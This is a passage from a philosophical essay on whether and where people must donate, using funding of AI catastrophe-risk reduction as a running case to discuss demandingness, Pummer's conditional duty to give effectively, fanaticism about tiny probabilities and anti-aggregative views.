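The phrase "comparatively minor" can mean two things. If it means that the agent's sacrifice is small by ordinary standards, the argument may apply to a $50 gift but never requires a large sacrifice. If it means that the sacrifice is small *compared with the stakes*, then even the agent's life is a minor sacrifice when the future of humanity is in question, and the duty has hardly any limit.

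Mogensen (2020), in *Moral demands and the far future*, works out how demanding the duty could become. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10 million billion people could live in the future. On a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is then worth 100 million lives. The $1,000 gift imagined earlier, which cut the risk by one in ten million, would save a billion lives in expectation instead of 800.

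The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, which we can call *k*. In Mogensen's simple version, an act is required only if it maximises

own welfare + (1/*k*) × everyone else's welfare.

If *k* is 100, a person may let up to 100 strangers die to save herself. She must also accept up to a one in 100 risk of death if that would certainly save one stranger. The table gives the formula's results for a few values of *k*, using Mogensen's estimate of the future population.

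| Weight on one's own life (*k*) | Highest risk of death one must accept to save one child | Cut in extinction risk above which one must die |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |

None of these weights gives sensible answers in both columns. A weight of 100 seems reasonable at the pond, but it requires people to die for an imperceptible change in the risk of extinction. A weight of 10 billion still requires them to die to cut that risk by slightly more than one in a million, yet it lets a passer-by leave a child to drown if wading in carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. The problem gets worse if there is even a 1% chance that our descendants will settle other stars and create digital minds, because the weight might then have to exceed a hundred billion billion. At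 that weight, a person would not have to take the risk of an ordinary drive to the supermarket even if it were certain to save billions of people.

The duty is so demanding almost entirely because we count future people. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, cutting extinction risk by one in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation, so someone who may give their own life 100 times the weight of a stranger's need not die to achieve it. We can argue for some sacrifice to prevent an AI catastrophe without counting future people, but not for unlimited sacrifice.

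Some philosophers have hoped that extreme demands would fade in a fairer world, because they think these demands come from the emergency of global poverty. Mogensen replies with a simple economic model in which nobody is poor because of injustice and everyone does their fair share. Every generation is the same size and shares its wealth equally. In each period, savings earn 4% and there is a 0.1% chance of extinction. A given percentage increase in consumption is equally valuable to everyone. The best share of output to save is then the return minus the extinction risk, divided by the return, or (4 − 0.1)/4, which is 97.5%. Mogensen accepts that the model is very unrealistic, but James Mirrlees's attempt at a more realistic one still gave savings rates of up to 50%.

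Derek Parfit responded to this sort of result by limiting the sacrifices that morality can require for future generations. If the limit is a fixed amount, a donor who has reached it may stop giving, however many future lives are at stake. But she may also refuse to pay another $50 that is certain to save everyone on Earth, which is absurd. The distinction between rare and frequent rescues helps here. Nobody expects to get that opportunity twice, so we can make an exception for it without obliging her to answer every appeal that mentions extinction.

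Charlotte Unruh thinks the duty to help is limited from the start, so people don't need to point to a personal cost to justify not doing more. She argues that we must help others often enough, but have no general duty to choose what is best for them, even when doing so would cost us little. She defends this view in a chapter on whether we have a moral duty to make the future go best, and was due to give a talk called *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best* in April 2026.

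Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* objects with a version of Singer's pond. A man has his finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person. He doesn't press it, because he is committed to music and the rescue would not advance that cause. His refusal is plainly indecent. Chappell then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only the first one he presses will work. Some people may think the man is free to choose the arts over one life, but hardly anyone would let him choose them over preventing a genocide.

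I think this shows that stakes matter, and that Unruh's view is too permissive about choices that require no sacrifice. But pressing a button is such a choice, so the example can't show how much more a donor must sacrifice when the stakes rise. Chappell also argues that good people want to make the best choice whether or not anyone calls it a duty. That is good advice for a donor, but a fundraiser who says refusing would be wrong still has to show that there is a duty.

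Other critics question whether good consequences create a duty in the way the first premise requires. Heikkinen argues that the premise conflicts with views on which many small claims cannot always outweigh one large claim. On such a view, a person might not have to die to give billions of others a tiny increase in their chance of survival. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. If we leave the future worse than it could have been, the people living then may have no complaint, since they would not otherwise have existed. This problem weakens the case for large sacrifices on behalf of the far future, but it doesn't affect the claims of people who are already alive and could die in an AI catastrophe.

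Suppose a donor's limit is $10,000 a year, after allowing for the stakes. If she has already given $10,000 to buy malaria nets, she can decline to give $50 to an AI safety project because she has done enough. If she has given only $2,000, she still owes $8,000 and can't refuse because of the cost, but the malaria charity, the treaty campaign and the mathematical institute are all candidates for that money. A cost limit can therefore defeat a specific duty to fund one of them, but it can't create one. Greaves and MacAskill's call for a near-best option is relevant to which she should choose, and it is most plausible when every choice costs her the same.

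## If you give at all, must you give where it does most good?

Suppose a donor has already given as much as morality requires, so she may keep her next $1,000, but she gives it away anyway. Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), argues that she is still not free to send it wherever she likes. Many people would say she is, since she would have done nothing wrong by spending it on a holiday. Pummer estimates that about half of the 300 or more people he has raised this view with found it plausible.

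In his view, donors often have a conditional duty. They may keep their money, but if they give it, they must not choose a charity that does much less good than another they could have supported. In a standard example of how much charities can differ, $40,000 could either train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or pay for surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, in 2,000 blind people abroad.

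Pummer's main argument uses two runaway trains. One is heading for a stranger stuck on track A, and the other for a hundred strangers stuck on track B. A bystander can stop either train by putting her arm on the track, but she will lose the arm, and the tracks are too far apart for her to stop both. Pummer assumes the bystander isn't required to sacrifice an arm, even to save a hundred people. But if she does sacrifice it, it seems wrong to save the one stranger instead of the hundred.

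Her excuse for doing nothing is that she would lose an arm by helping. That does not excuse choosing track A, where she loses the arm anyway and lets ninety-nine more people die than she had to. Pummer draws a general principle from the case, which he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. The weak form holds that it is wrong to do something much worse, from an impartial point of view, than another available act if the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and all else is equal.

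Our donor needed this extra principle when she had ten projects to choose from, the best saving ten lives and the worst only one. With it, she can compare each project with the best one instead of with its neighbour on the list, so she can rule out the project that saves one life without deciding exactly where "much worse" begins. The principle also gives people who accept only Singer's moderate principle a reason not to choose that project.

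A donor might reply that the money is hers, so she can do as she likes with it. Pummer thinks property rights are too weak to support this. If $1,000 would save either one stranger or a hundred, at the same cost to her, owning the money hardly makes it all right to save the one. He says the same about a general freedom to do less good than we could.

### What if the donor prefers the worse charity?

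The weak principle has an obvious loophole. Pummer counts any setback to a person's projects and personal concerns as a loss, along with any reduction in well-being. A donor who cares slightly more about blindness than cancer would therefore lose something by giving to a cancer charity, so the weak principle would not apply, however much more good the cancer charity did.

To close the loophole, Pummer changes the trains example so that a bystander who saves the hundred loses her arm and also gets a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one. He therefore accepts a slightly stronger principle, which applies even when the better act requires a slightly greater sacrifice. A moderate version would apply when the sacrifice is moderately greater, and a strong version even when it is much greater. He finds these versions less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows. The kind of sacrifice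 may matter too. He suspects that we can ask a donor to accept a moderate setback to her projects, but is less sure about a moderate loss of well-being.

McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, tests this with the case of Leona Helmsley, an American hotel owner who left billions of dollars when she died. Most of it went to a charitable trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs, and she had deleted a clause about medical care for poor people. McMahan thinks she had no moral right to most of this money. But she presumably had a right to some of it, and she cared about dogs while apparently disliking most people. If the sacrifice of giving that part away meant that she didn't have to give it to anyone, the *additional* sacrifice of helping people instead of dogs would seem to mean that she didn't have to choose people if she did give.

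Pummer replies that it depends on how much more the donor would have to sacrifice. If a rich dog lover would sacrifice only slightly more by giving to a much better charity, she ought to choose it, just as the bystander ought to put up with the sore throat. He allows that people who are very badly off, or who have already made very large sacrifices for others, may not have to make even a small further one. His reply works when the donor only mildly prefers the less effective charity. It is less convincing for someone who has spent forty years running a dog shelter, because one of the stronger principles might be needed to show that she must give elsewhere.

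Attachment to a cause doesn't fully exempt a donor from having to give effectively. Someone who cares deeply about blindness, but equally about every charity that fights it, can't use her attachment to justify choosing a very wasteful one. Pummer allows that a donor who splits her gift might be entitled to give part of it to a cause close to her heart, but she could not then give the rest to another charity that does little good.

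### The All or Nothing Problem

The philosopher Joe Horton found a puzzle in this sort of duty, which he called the All or Nothing Problem. Two children are about to die. You can save one of them by sacrificing both your arms, or save both of them by making exactly the same sacrifice. The argument goes like this:

1. It is permissible to save neither child, because you would lose your arms.
2. It is wrong to save only one, because saving both would cost you no more.
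3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is very hard to accept. Suppose the rescuer dislikes one of the children and will not save both. If he follows this advice, the other child dies as well.

Horton rejects the first step for anyone who is willing to make the sacrifice. If you would give up your arms to save one child, you can't use the loss of your arms as a reason for not saving the second, so you ought to save both. If you won't do that, you should do the next best thing and save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties. First, everyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes one goes beyond their duty. Second, generous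 people seem to have more demanding duties than mean ones on this view. Suppose two people both keep their arms, one who was willing to give them up but loved them too much, and one who never considered it. It would be odd if only the first had done wrong.

Pummer accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, which seems right in ordinary cases but goes badly wrong in others. If it is fine to say something nice or to say nothing, and wrong to say something nasty, then someone who won't say anything nice should keep quiet. But suppose one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also stops another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may surely refuse to press either, but it would be wrong to press the first and let the other child lose a foot for no reason. Step 3 then implies that someone who won't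 press the second button ought to press neither and let all hundred children die.

His alternative is a conditional permission. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one. Someone who saves only one still acts wrongly, because he could have saved both, but nobody should tell him to leave both children to die instead. If there are three children and the sacrifice is the same however many you save, you ought to save all three or none. If you won't save all three, you may save two or none, but not just one.

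In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz argues that permissibility depends on two separate things, which explains why a wrong act can be no worse than a permissible one. Moral reasons make an act better, while prerogatives make it easier to justify without making it better. We tend to imagine instead a single scale from worst to best, with every permissible act above a bar. On that scale, if saving nobody clears the bar, saving one child must clear it too. To illustrate Muñoz's account with invented numbers, let each child's life provide 10 points of moral reason, and let the right to keep your arms be worth 50 points of prerogative.

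| Act | Moral reasons | Prerogative | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 0 | 50 | 50 | Permissible |
| Save one | 10 | 0 | 10 | Wrong |
| Save both | 20 | 0 | 20 | Permissible |

On this account, an act is wrong if the moral reasons for some alternative exceed all the reasons, moral or not, for the act itself. Saving only one child is wrong because the reasons for it come to 10 points, and the moral reasons for saving both come to 20. Saving neither is permissible because keeping your arms counts for 50. Muñoz writes that a right not to sacrifice does not entail "a right to waste your sacrifice". Saving one child is still better than saving neither, since only moral reasons determine which act is better. If there were six children, the moral reasons for saving them all would come to 60 points, and you would have a duty to save them.

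This seems to me the best answer to the puzzle, because it explains the verdicts without making them depend on how generous the rescuer feels. It also applies to a donor who will support one mediocre AI safety project or nothing. She ought to choose a better project if she gives, but that is no reason to talk her out of the only gift she is willing to make.

A donor who means to give could use the conditional duty as an excuse to keep her money, since she can't violate it if she gives nothing. Pummer leaves open whether this is wrong, or permissible but a sign of bad character. He adds that the overall result could still be better if even a few donors switched charities. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues report that experts estimated the best charities for the global poor to be 100 times as effective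 as the average one, while members of the public guessed 1.5 times. On the experts' figure, if 100 people gave equal amounts to an average charity, and then 98 stopped giving and the other two switched to the best one, those two gifts would do twice as much good as all 100 did before.

### Are donations like rescues?

McMahan doubts that the duty carries over from rescues to donations. He starts with Shelly Kagan's example of a woman who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and saves the bird instead of the child. She didn't have to go in, but saving the bird was clearly wrong. McMahan imagines someone objecting that everyone else stayed outside and did nothing, so it is hard to believe that she alone did wrong when nobody else did any good.

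He calls this reasoning specious in Kagan's case. Once she was inside, the woman had already taken the risk and could save the child without further sacrifice, while the people outside could not. On Muñoz's account, her act may still have been better than theirs, even though theirs was permissible and hers was wrong. Pummer replies more generally that whether an act is wrong can depend on what else the person could have done. Saving the bird would have been fine if there had been no child.

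McMahan then changes the example. The child is near one door and the bird near another, and there is only time to go in once. Now the woman has to choose which to save before she takes the risk, so she can never save the child without taking a further risk. Most donations are like this, because donors usually choose a charity before they part with the money. McMahan concludes that the explanation for Kagan's case doesn't apply to most donations.

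The difference is real, but Pummer's trains have the same structure as the two doors. The bystander has to choose a track before she loses her arm, and it still seems wrong to save the one. McMahan admits that he finds it counterintuitive that the woman may choose the bird's door, and he sees that his argument has worse implications. Suppose there are two optional ways to rescue somebody that require the same sacrifice, but one would injure the person being rescued. His reasoning suggests that the rescuer may choose the harmful way, since she must choose before making any sacrifice. That is a strong reason to think the order of events can't be what matters.

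McMahan ends by suggesting, as a compromise, that a less effective gift might be wrong, because the donor ought to have made a better one, but not impermissible, because it is still better than keeping the money. He isn't confident that this idea is coherent. Pummer's conditional permission gives much the same result without requiring that an act be both wrong and not impermissible.

Even if McMahan is right about ordinary donations, his explanation would still cover some donors. Many wealthy people put money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they can recommend grants to charities but can't take the money back. By the time they choose where the money goes, they have already made the sacrifice, so they are in the same position as the woman who has found the child and the bird.

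Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, raises a more fundamental objection. He thinks Pummer and Horton only half-heartedly reject consequentialism, the view that we must always bring about the best outcome, because they still assume that we should do the most good unless some sacrifice excuses us. Sinclair prefers to start from the claims that particular people have on us. On a view like this, leaving the second child behind is wrong because she has a claim to be rescued when saving her requires no extra sacrifice, and we don't need a general duty to produce the best results to explain why.

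That makes it harder to extend the argument from rescues to charity. It would work only if everyone a donor could help had a claim on her, which Sinclair thinks is open to dispute. Even if they all do, the duty would cover only gifts that meet people's claims, not every kind of good deed. It also might not always require her to help the larger number. If one person's claim conflicts with the claims of five others, someone who takes seriously that they are separate people may deny that the five claims add up to a bigger one.

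Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, offer a principle for people with this sort of view. They first defend Costless Good, on which it is wrong to make a sacrifice to promote some good when the same sacrifice could have promoted a greater good. They accept that this is controversial, so they also offer Costless Aid, on which people have a claim to your help if they are badly enough off and you can benefit them enough. If you make a sacrifice to satisfy some of these claims, it is wrong not to satisfy a weightier set that would have required the same sacrifice.

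Costless Aid deals with part of Sinclair's objection, because it no longer requires donors to maximise every kind of good. But it still works only if distant strangers have claims on the donor and there is some way to tell which set of claims is weightier. The usual view is that numbers matter when the claims are equally serious. Pummer cites survey data in which the overwhelming majority of people would save many strangers rather than a few. Someone who rejects that view could accept that we must not waste a sacrifice and still think a donor may help the smaller group.

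AI safety is a harder case for Costless Aid than malaria. In the earlier hypothetical, a $1,000 gift lowered everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. If a person has a claim only when the donor can benefit her enough, it is not obvious that such a small reduction gives anyone a claim. A theory that adds up expected benefits avoids this problem, but it is closer to the approach Sinclair rejects.

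### Do people think ineffective giving is wrong?

Most people don't seem to accept the conditional duty when they think about charities. In experiments described in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) asked one group of participants to imagine getting leaflets from two charities that protect children from malaria. One charity could save ten times as many children as the other with the same money, but worked in a different town. Most participants said it would not be wrong to give nothing, and that it would not be wrong to give to the less effective charity either.

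Another group imagined a pond in which they could save either ten drowning children or one other child, at no risk to themselves. On average, these participants thought they had to save somebody, and they were more inclined than the first group to say that they had to choose the more effective option. The comparison suggests that people feel freer to choose how they help when they think helping is optional. It doesn't test the conditional duty directly, because rescuing somebody from the pond was already a duty.

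In five preliminary studies, Caviola and Schubert (2020, *Is it obligatory to donate effectively?*) found two exceptions to this tolerance of less effective giving. Participants thought it was wrong to choose the less effective option when nobody else could help, or when the more effective option would save everyone the other would save and more people besides. The second exception matches Horton's case of the two children. Choosing between charities is usually different, because switching from one to the other leaves some people without the donor's help.

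The first exception raises a problem for Pummer. The bystander is the only person who can stop either train, and that may be part of why we judge her so strictly. A donor is rarely the only person who could give. But this doesn't seem to excuse a donor who chooses the worse charity when nobody else will fund the better one. If other people will fund it, her money may do more good elsewhere, and then she isn't choosing the worse option.

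Our standards also depend on whose job it is to get results. Schubert and Caviola describe a study by Jonathan Berman and colleagues in which participants learned that arthritis research was a more effective use of money than cancer research. Most still thought a donor should support cancer research, the more emotionally appealing cause, but that the president of a medical research centre should put arthritis first. The patients would gain as much from the donor's money as from the president's, but the president has a responsibility to use it well.

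Most people could be wrong about charity, so the conditional duty may still exist. Pummer can argue that their judgments about rescues are clearer, and that they should revise their judgments about donations to match. But a fundraiser can't present the conditional duty as something nearly everybody already accepts, as Singer could with the duty to save a drowning child.

### When there is no best charity

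Even if the donor accepts the conditional duty, she may find no single best charity for her $1,000. Pummer allows that there may be only an "upper set" of charities, each better than any charity outside it. Those inside may be roughly equal, or too different to compare precisely, or we may have no idea how to rank them. He thinks this is especially likely with charitable causes.

For example, a donor could buy malaria nets, support a campaign for a treaty to slow AI development, fund the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, or pay for new curtains at her old school. If the curtains would do far less good than the nets and she has no great attachment to the school, the conditional duty rules them out. She may also rule out an AI safety project that pays ten times as much as another to train equally good researchers. But if she can't tell whether the nets, the campaign or the institute would do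 the most good, none of the three is clearly much worse than the others, and she may choose any of them.

A small advantage is not enough to change this. Suppose a foundation offers to add $100 to any $1,000 gift to the institute. If the institute and the nets had been exactly equal, the extra money would make the institute slightly better. But if the donor had no idea how to compare $1,000 worth of mathematics with $1,000 worth of nets, she will hardly find it easier with $1,100 worth of mathematics. Even a definite 10% advantage would not make the nets *much* worse, as Pummer's principle requires. An offer to multiply her gift by a hundred might be enough.

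The conditional duty would require her to choose AI safety only if at least one AI safety project would do much more good with her money than anything she could fund outside the field. It would require her to choose the institute in particular only if the institute would also do much more good than the treaty campaign and every other AI safety project she could support. Pummer says his argument works equally well with expected good, so she doesn't need to know that the institute will succeed. The invented figure of 800 lives for $1,000 would, if correct, far exceed what the nets could do, but she would need evidence for it.

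A donor doesn't have to investigate every charity. McMahan describes the duty as depending on the evidence a donor can reasonably be expected to gather. This limit matters because even people who want to give effectively typically don't know how, according to a review by Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021). A donor who has made a reasonable effort and still can't rank the nets against the institute doesn't fail in her duty by choosing either.

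The comparison also depends on whose lives count. Some people think that a future with many more happy people would be much better, but that we do nothing wrong by not creating them. To allow for this, Pummer is willing to restrict his principle to acts that are worse because they fail to help people who already exist. A donor who accepts that restriction can't rule out funding the nets by pointing to trillions of future lives that AI safety work might make possible. She would have to show that the institute does much more for people alive now.

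Pummer also assumes that none of the charities causes harm. That is doubtful for some AI safety work, which may unintentionally help make AI systems more powerful or easier to sell, an effect called capability spillover. If this makes the danger worse, the donor has to subtract the harm from the expected benefit. She may also need a stronger justification for contributing to harm than for failing to prevent it, in which case other things are not equal between the institute and the nets.

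The conditional duty can also count against AI safety. If the donor has good evidence that an AI safety project will make almost no difference to the risk, and that bed nets would do far more good, she ought not to choose the project just because its subject is important. As with any other cause, an attachment to the subject could justify a somewhat less effective gift, but a mild interest in AI would not.

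## Does lowering a small chance of catastrophe count as preventing harm?

A donation to AI safety changes only the probability of a catastrophe, so Singer's principle covers it only if lowering a risk counts as preventing harm. Beckstead, Singer and Wage's suggestion about catastrophic risks leads to an expected-value version of the principle, under which a person who can lower the probability of something very bad ought to do so if the expected harm this removes is large enough compared with her sacrifice. In Singer's pond example, rescuing the child cuts the child's risk of death from near certainty to almost nothing, so both versions require the rescue.

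A tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe can save several lives in expectation and still almost certainly save nobody. Suppose a donor has $5,000. She can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save one dying patient, or support an AI safety project and lower by one in a billion the chance that all eight billion people alive will die. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, but per dollar it is 500 times smaller than the one in ten million imagined earlier for a $1,000 gift. The project saves eight lives in expectation, about eight times as many as the operation, but it has a 99.9999999% chance of saving nobody.

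A donor could think that she should fund the project rather than take a holiday, but that she should help the patient first. Some objections to the expected-value version of the duty affect only her choice between the project and the patient, while others would allow her to spend the money on a holiday instead.

### Small reductions that add up

We often treat lowering a small risk as a way of preventing harm. A car journey in the United States carries roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal injury, according to Francis (2024), *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. If a seat belt halves that chance, wearing it for one journey lowers a passenger's risk of dying by one in 20 million. On nearly every journey it makes no difference. But over 50,000 journeys it lowers her risk by about one in 400, and over a billion journeys by different people it saves about 50 lives. A father who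 leaves his daughter's belt undone because he thinks one in 20 million is practically nothing does something wrong, even if they get home safely.

Vaccines also reduce a small risk for each child, since most children who get one would never have died of the disease. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses a tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. A programme that gives millions of people a small benefit can save more lives than one that focuses on the few in most danger.

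These examples show that a small reduction in risk can matter morally, but they differ from the AI case. Car crashes are mostly separate events, so over a billion journeys seat belts are almost sure to save somebody, whereas extinction happens to everyone or to no one. Suppose a million donors each give $5,000, and each gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Together they spend $5 billion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the reduction Gowers had in mind, but there is still a 99.9% chance that they save nobody.

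The donors' money is not necessarily wasted if it ends up saving no one. A wall against a once-in-a-thousand-years flood may be worth building even though the town will probably not need it for generations. But neither the town nor the donors can justify the spending by being confident that it will save someone.

### May we ignore tiny chances?

Many people are reluctant to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Harris, summarizing Wilkinson's work, imagines someone choosing between mosquito nets that will probably save a life and a project to simulate human brains, which is probably physically impossible but would be immensely valuable if it worked. Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that any chance, however small, can outweigh a certain good if the stakes are high enough.

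One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended it. In its simplest form, we choose a threshold, say one in a million, and treat anything less likely as if it will not happen.

This simple form can't be right. In a lottery with a billion tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, so we would have to ignore every possible result. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that people who hold the view need a procedure for telling such cases from the ones they want to ignore, and that one kind of procedure brings the fanatical verdicts back. If the father applied the threshold, he also wouldn't bother with the seat belt. He could reply that he should consider all his daughter's journeys together,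 but a donor could then say the same about all gifts to AI safety. More careful versions of the view also expose people to money pumps, as Petra Kosonen has argued. In a money pump, someone accepts a series of trades that each look good to her and ends up with something worse than she could have had at the start.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has severe drawbacks. One of its arguments is that a 99% chance of saving ten people seems better than a certainty of saving one, a slightly lower chance of saving a hundred seems better again, and so on until the chance is minute and the number of people is astronomical. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain. Anyone who rejects one of these steps has to accept that, at that point, no number of extra lives can make up for a slightly lower chance of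 saving them.

Avoiding fanaticism can also make the right choice between two gifts depend on people who died long ago. If each extra good life adds less value when the world has already contained many others, a donor might need to know how many people lived well in ancient Egypt before choosing.

These are strong arguments against ignoring small chances altogether, but they don't settle what to do with the $5,000. Fanaticism implies that *some* number of lives would justify taking a one-in-a-billion chance, and eight billion may not be enough. If each step lowers the chance by 1% and multiplies the lives by ten, it takes about 2,060 steps to reach one in a billion, and by then the number of lives has more than 2,000 digits. A sequence that ends at eight billion lives needs much less generous steps, for example thirty steps that each halve the chance and multiply the lives by about 2.14.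 A cautious person might refuse the first of these because she would rather save one person for certain than have a 50% chance of saving slightly more than two. She could still accept all of Wilkinson's more generous steps.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* gives a fuller defence of the middle ground, contending that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that others raise problems that fanatics face too.

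### Which probability is small?

An asteroid big enough to cause a mass extinction hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of one in the next century is below one in a million. Someone who ignores chances that small has no reason to pay for a defence against such asteroids, even one that is sure to work. Published estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. If the risk is 10%, our donor's gift lowers it to 9.9999999%. The catastrophe is too likely to ignore whether or not she gives, so dismissing her gift would require a rule that ignores small chances of making a difference, not just unlikely outcomes.

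Christian Tarsney explores both kinds of rule in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026). He argues that a general policy of ignoring small differences leads people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A voter is in much the same position as the donor, since her candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning without her vote, which raises that chance very slightly.

Suppose, as a scaled-down example, that five rescue plans save different numbers of people depending on the suit of a card drawn at random. Someone choosing between the plans ignores any difference that arises in only one suit, because that suit has only a one in four chance of being drawn.

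| Plan | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each plan saves one more person than the plan before it in three suits, and three fewer in the remaining suit. She ignores the remaining suit, so she prefers plan 2 to plan 1, plan 3 to plan 2, and so on to plan 5. But plan 5 is the same as plan 1, so her preferences form a circle. If she ignored only differences that had a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering, the circle would have about a billion steps, and nobody could easily exploit it. Tarsney counts that in her favour but still thinks circular preferences are unacceptable.

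An upper limit on how good a world can be doesn't always help the sceptic either. Suppose a donor thinks humanity will probably survive and have an excellent future. Saving one more life then adds very little to a world already near the limit, so even a minute reduction in extinction risk can seem more valuable to her than saving that life.

Tarsney thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to such gambles and rules out only the extremes. The donor may rationally prefer to help the patient, but she can't rationally adopt a general rule that one-in-a-billion differences never count against a large enough certain benefit. In practice the range may be narrower, because we are already very uncertain about how good the rest of the world is. Once we add each gift's value to that uncertain total, the gift with the higher expected value may give a better chance of reaching every level of total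 value, in which case any sensible theory will favour it. Tarsney thinks this happens often, though not always.

On this view, a donor who chooses the AI safety project isn't necessarily making a mistake. But a fundraiser who says the donor would be wrong to choose the patient must show that the donor is required, not just permitted, to follow expected value.

Counting future generations makes the expected number of lives at stake much larger. But Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence may support probabilities for humanity's future under which extreme outcomes are too likely for an expected value to exist. Expected value theory alone could not then rank any real option above another. A donor who counts only the eight billion people alive now avoids this problem.

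### Do eight billion tiny claims outweigh one large one?

Another objection is that we shouldn't add up what different people stand to gain, even if all the arithmetic is right. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a bystander who can stop a train before it kills a man on the track, but only by making all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die however many passengers there are, even if their delays add up to more harm than his death.

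Some philosophers conclude that we should compare people's claims one at a time and never add them up. Others would add up only *relevant* claims, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, called partial aggregation, saving ten people from paralysis can outweigh saving one from death, but sparing any number of people a delay can't.

Curran applies both views to AI. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. The research would halve the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, from one in a million to one in two million, which would save 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that Arthur must nevertheless treat the patients, so people who are sceptical about adding up claims should think it wrong for him to fund the research.

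She reaches this verdict in two ways. The first judges each choice by people's prospects, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. Each patient goes from certain death to almost certain survival, while each of the 100 million has their chance of living raised by one in two million. To decide whether such a small claim is relevant, she asks whether a person may refuse to save a stranger to avoid the same loss herself. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him if he crosses. He ought to cross, so a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to someone else's near-certain death.

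In the $5,000 case each person's risk falls by even less, about a hundredth of the risk of one car journey. Losing $5,000 is worse for the donor than a one-in-a-billion risk is for anyone else, since people run much greater risks to go shopping. So if we compare claims strictly one at a time, she may keep the money even if there is no patient.

Curran's second way, the *ex post* view, is to judge by the final outcome, meaning whether *someone* will die, whoever it turns out to be. This can change the verdict. Suppose a third use of the $5,000 would remove a pollutant from the air and lower each person's separate chance of dying by one in a billion. Everyone's prospects would improve exactly as much as with the AI project. But cleaner air would save about eight people, and the chance that it would save nobody is only about one in 3,000.

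| Gift | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving nobody | Judged by prospects | Judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1 | Almost zero | Beats both others | Beats AI safety only |
| Cleaner air | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Loses to the operation | Beats the operation |
| AI safety | 8 | 99.9999999% | Loses to the operation | Loses to the operation |

The air and AI gifts have the same expected value. Zameska discusses a principle called Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which some philosophers think the outcome view should respect and which would presumably treat the two gifts alike. Curran replies that averages have no moral importance in themselves and matter only when they track what we can expect to happen. If Arthur saves the ten patients, he can't expect anyone to die as a result, and if he lets them die, he can't tell them that he expected to save anyone else.

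Curran argues that the claims are weak mainly because the reduction in risk is small, whatever the risk was to begin with. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49.9999999% improves each person's chances by only one in a billion. She allows that people who face a large risk have poor prospects, which might give their claims some extra weight. Even so, showing that the danger from AI is much greater than one in a million does little to answer her objection.

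The conflict is awkward for longtermists who want support from non-utilitarians. Greaves and MacAskill presented strong longtermism as compatible with a wide range of ethical views. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, disputes this for both views that restrict adding up different people's interests. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran makes a similar case about contractualism, the view that our actions must be justifiable to each person.

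But both ways of judging have problems. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, and gives each a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. Before anyone is vaccinated, the vaccine may be in every child's interest, yet it will kill about 100 of them. Judging by outcomes seems to forbid it, because sparing someone a non-fatal illness seems less important than saving a life. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) recommends judging by prospects, which allows the vaccine.

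Francis gives an example in which judging by prospects does badly. A lottery will choose 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or a Californian called Ted, who faces certain death. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on this view we should save Ted and let the 800 die. Frick accepts that individual claims are only part of morality and that people's well-being gives us further reasons. Francis replies that if those reasons can give the right answer about the lottery without letting headaches outweigh deaths, the original theory seems unnecessary.

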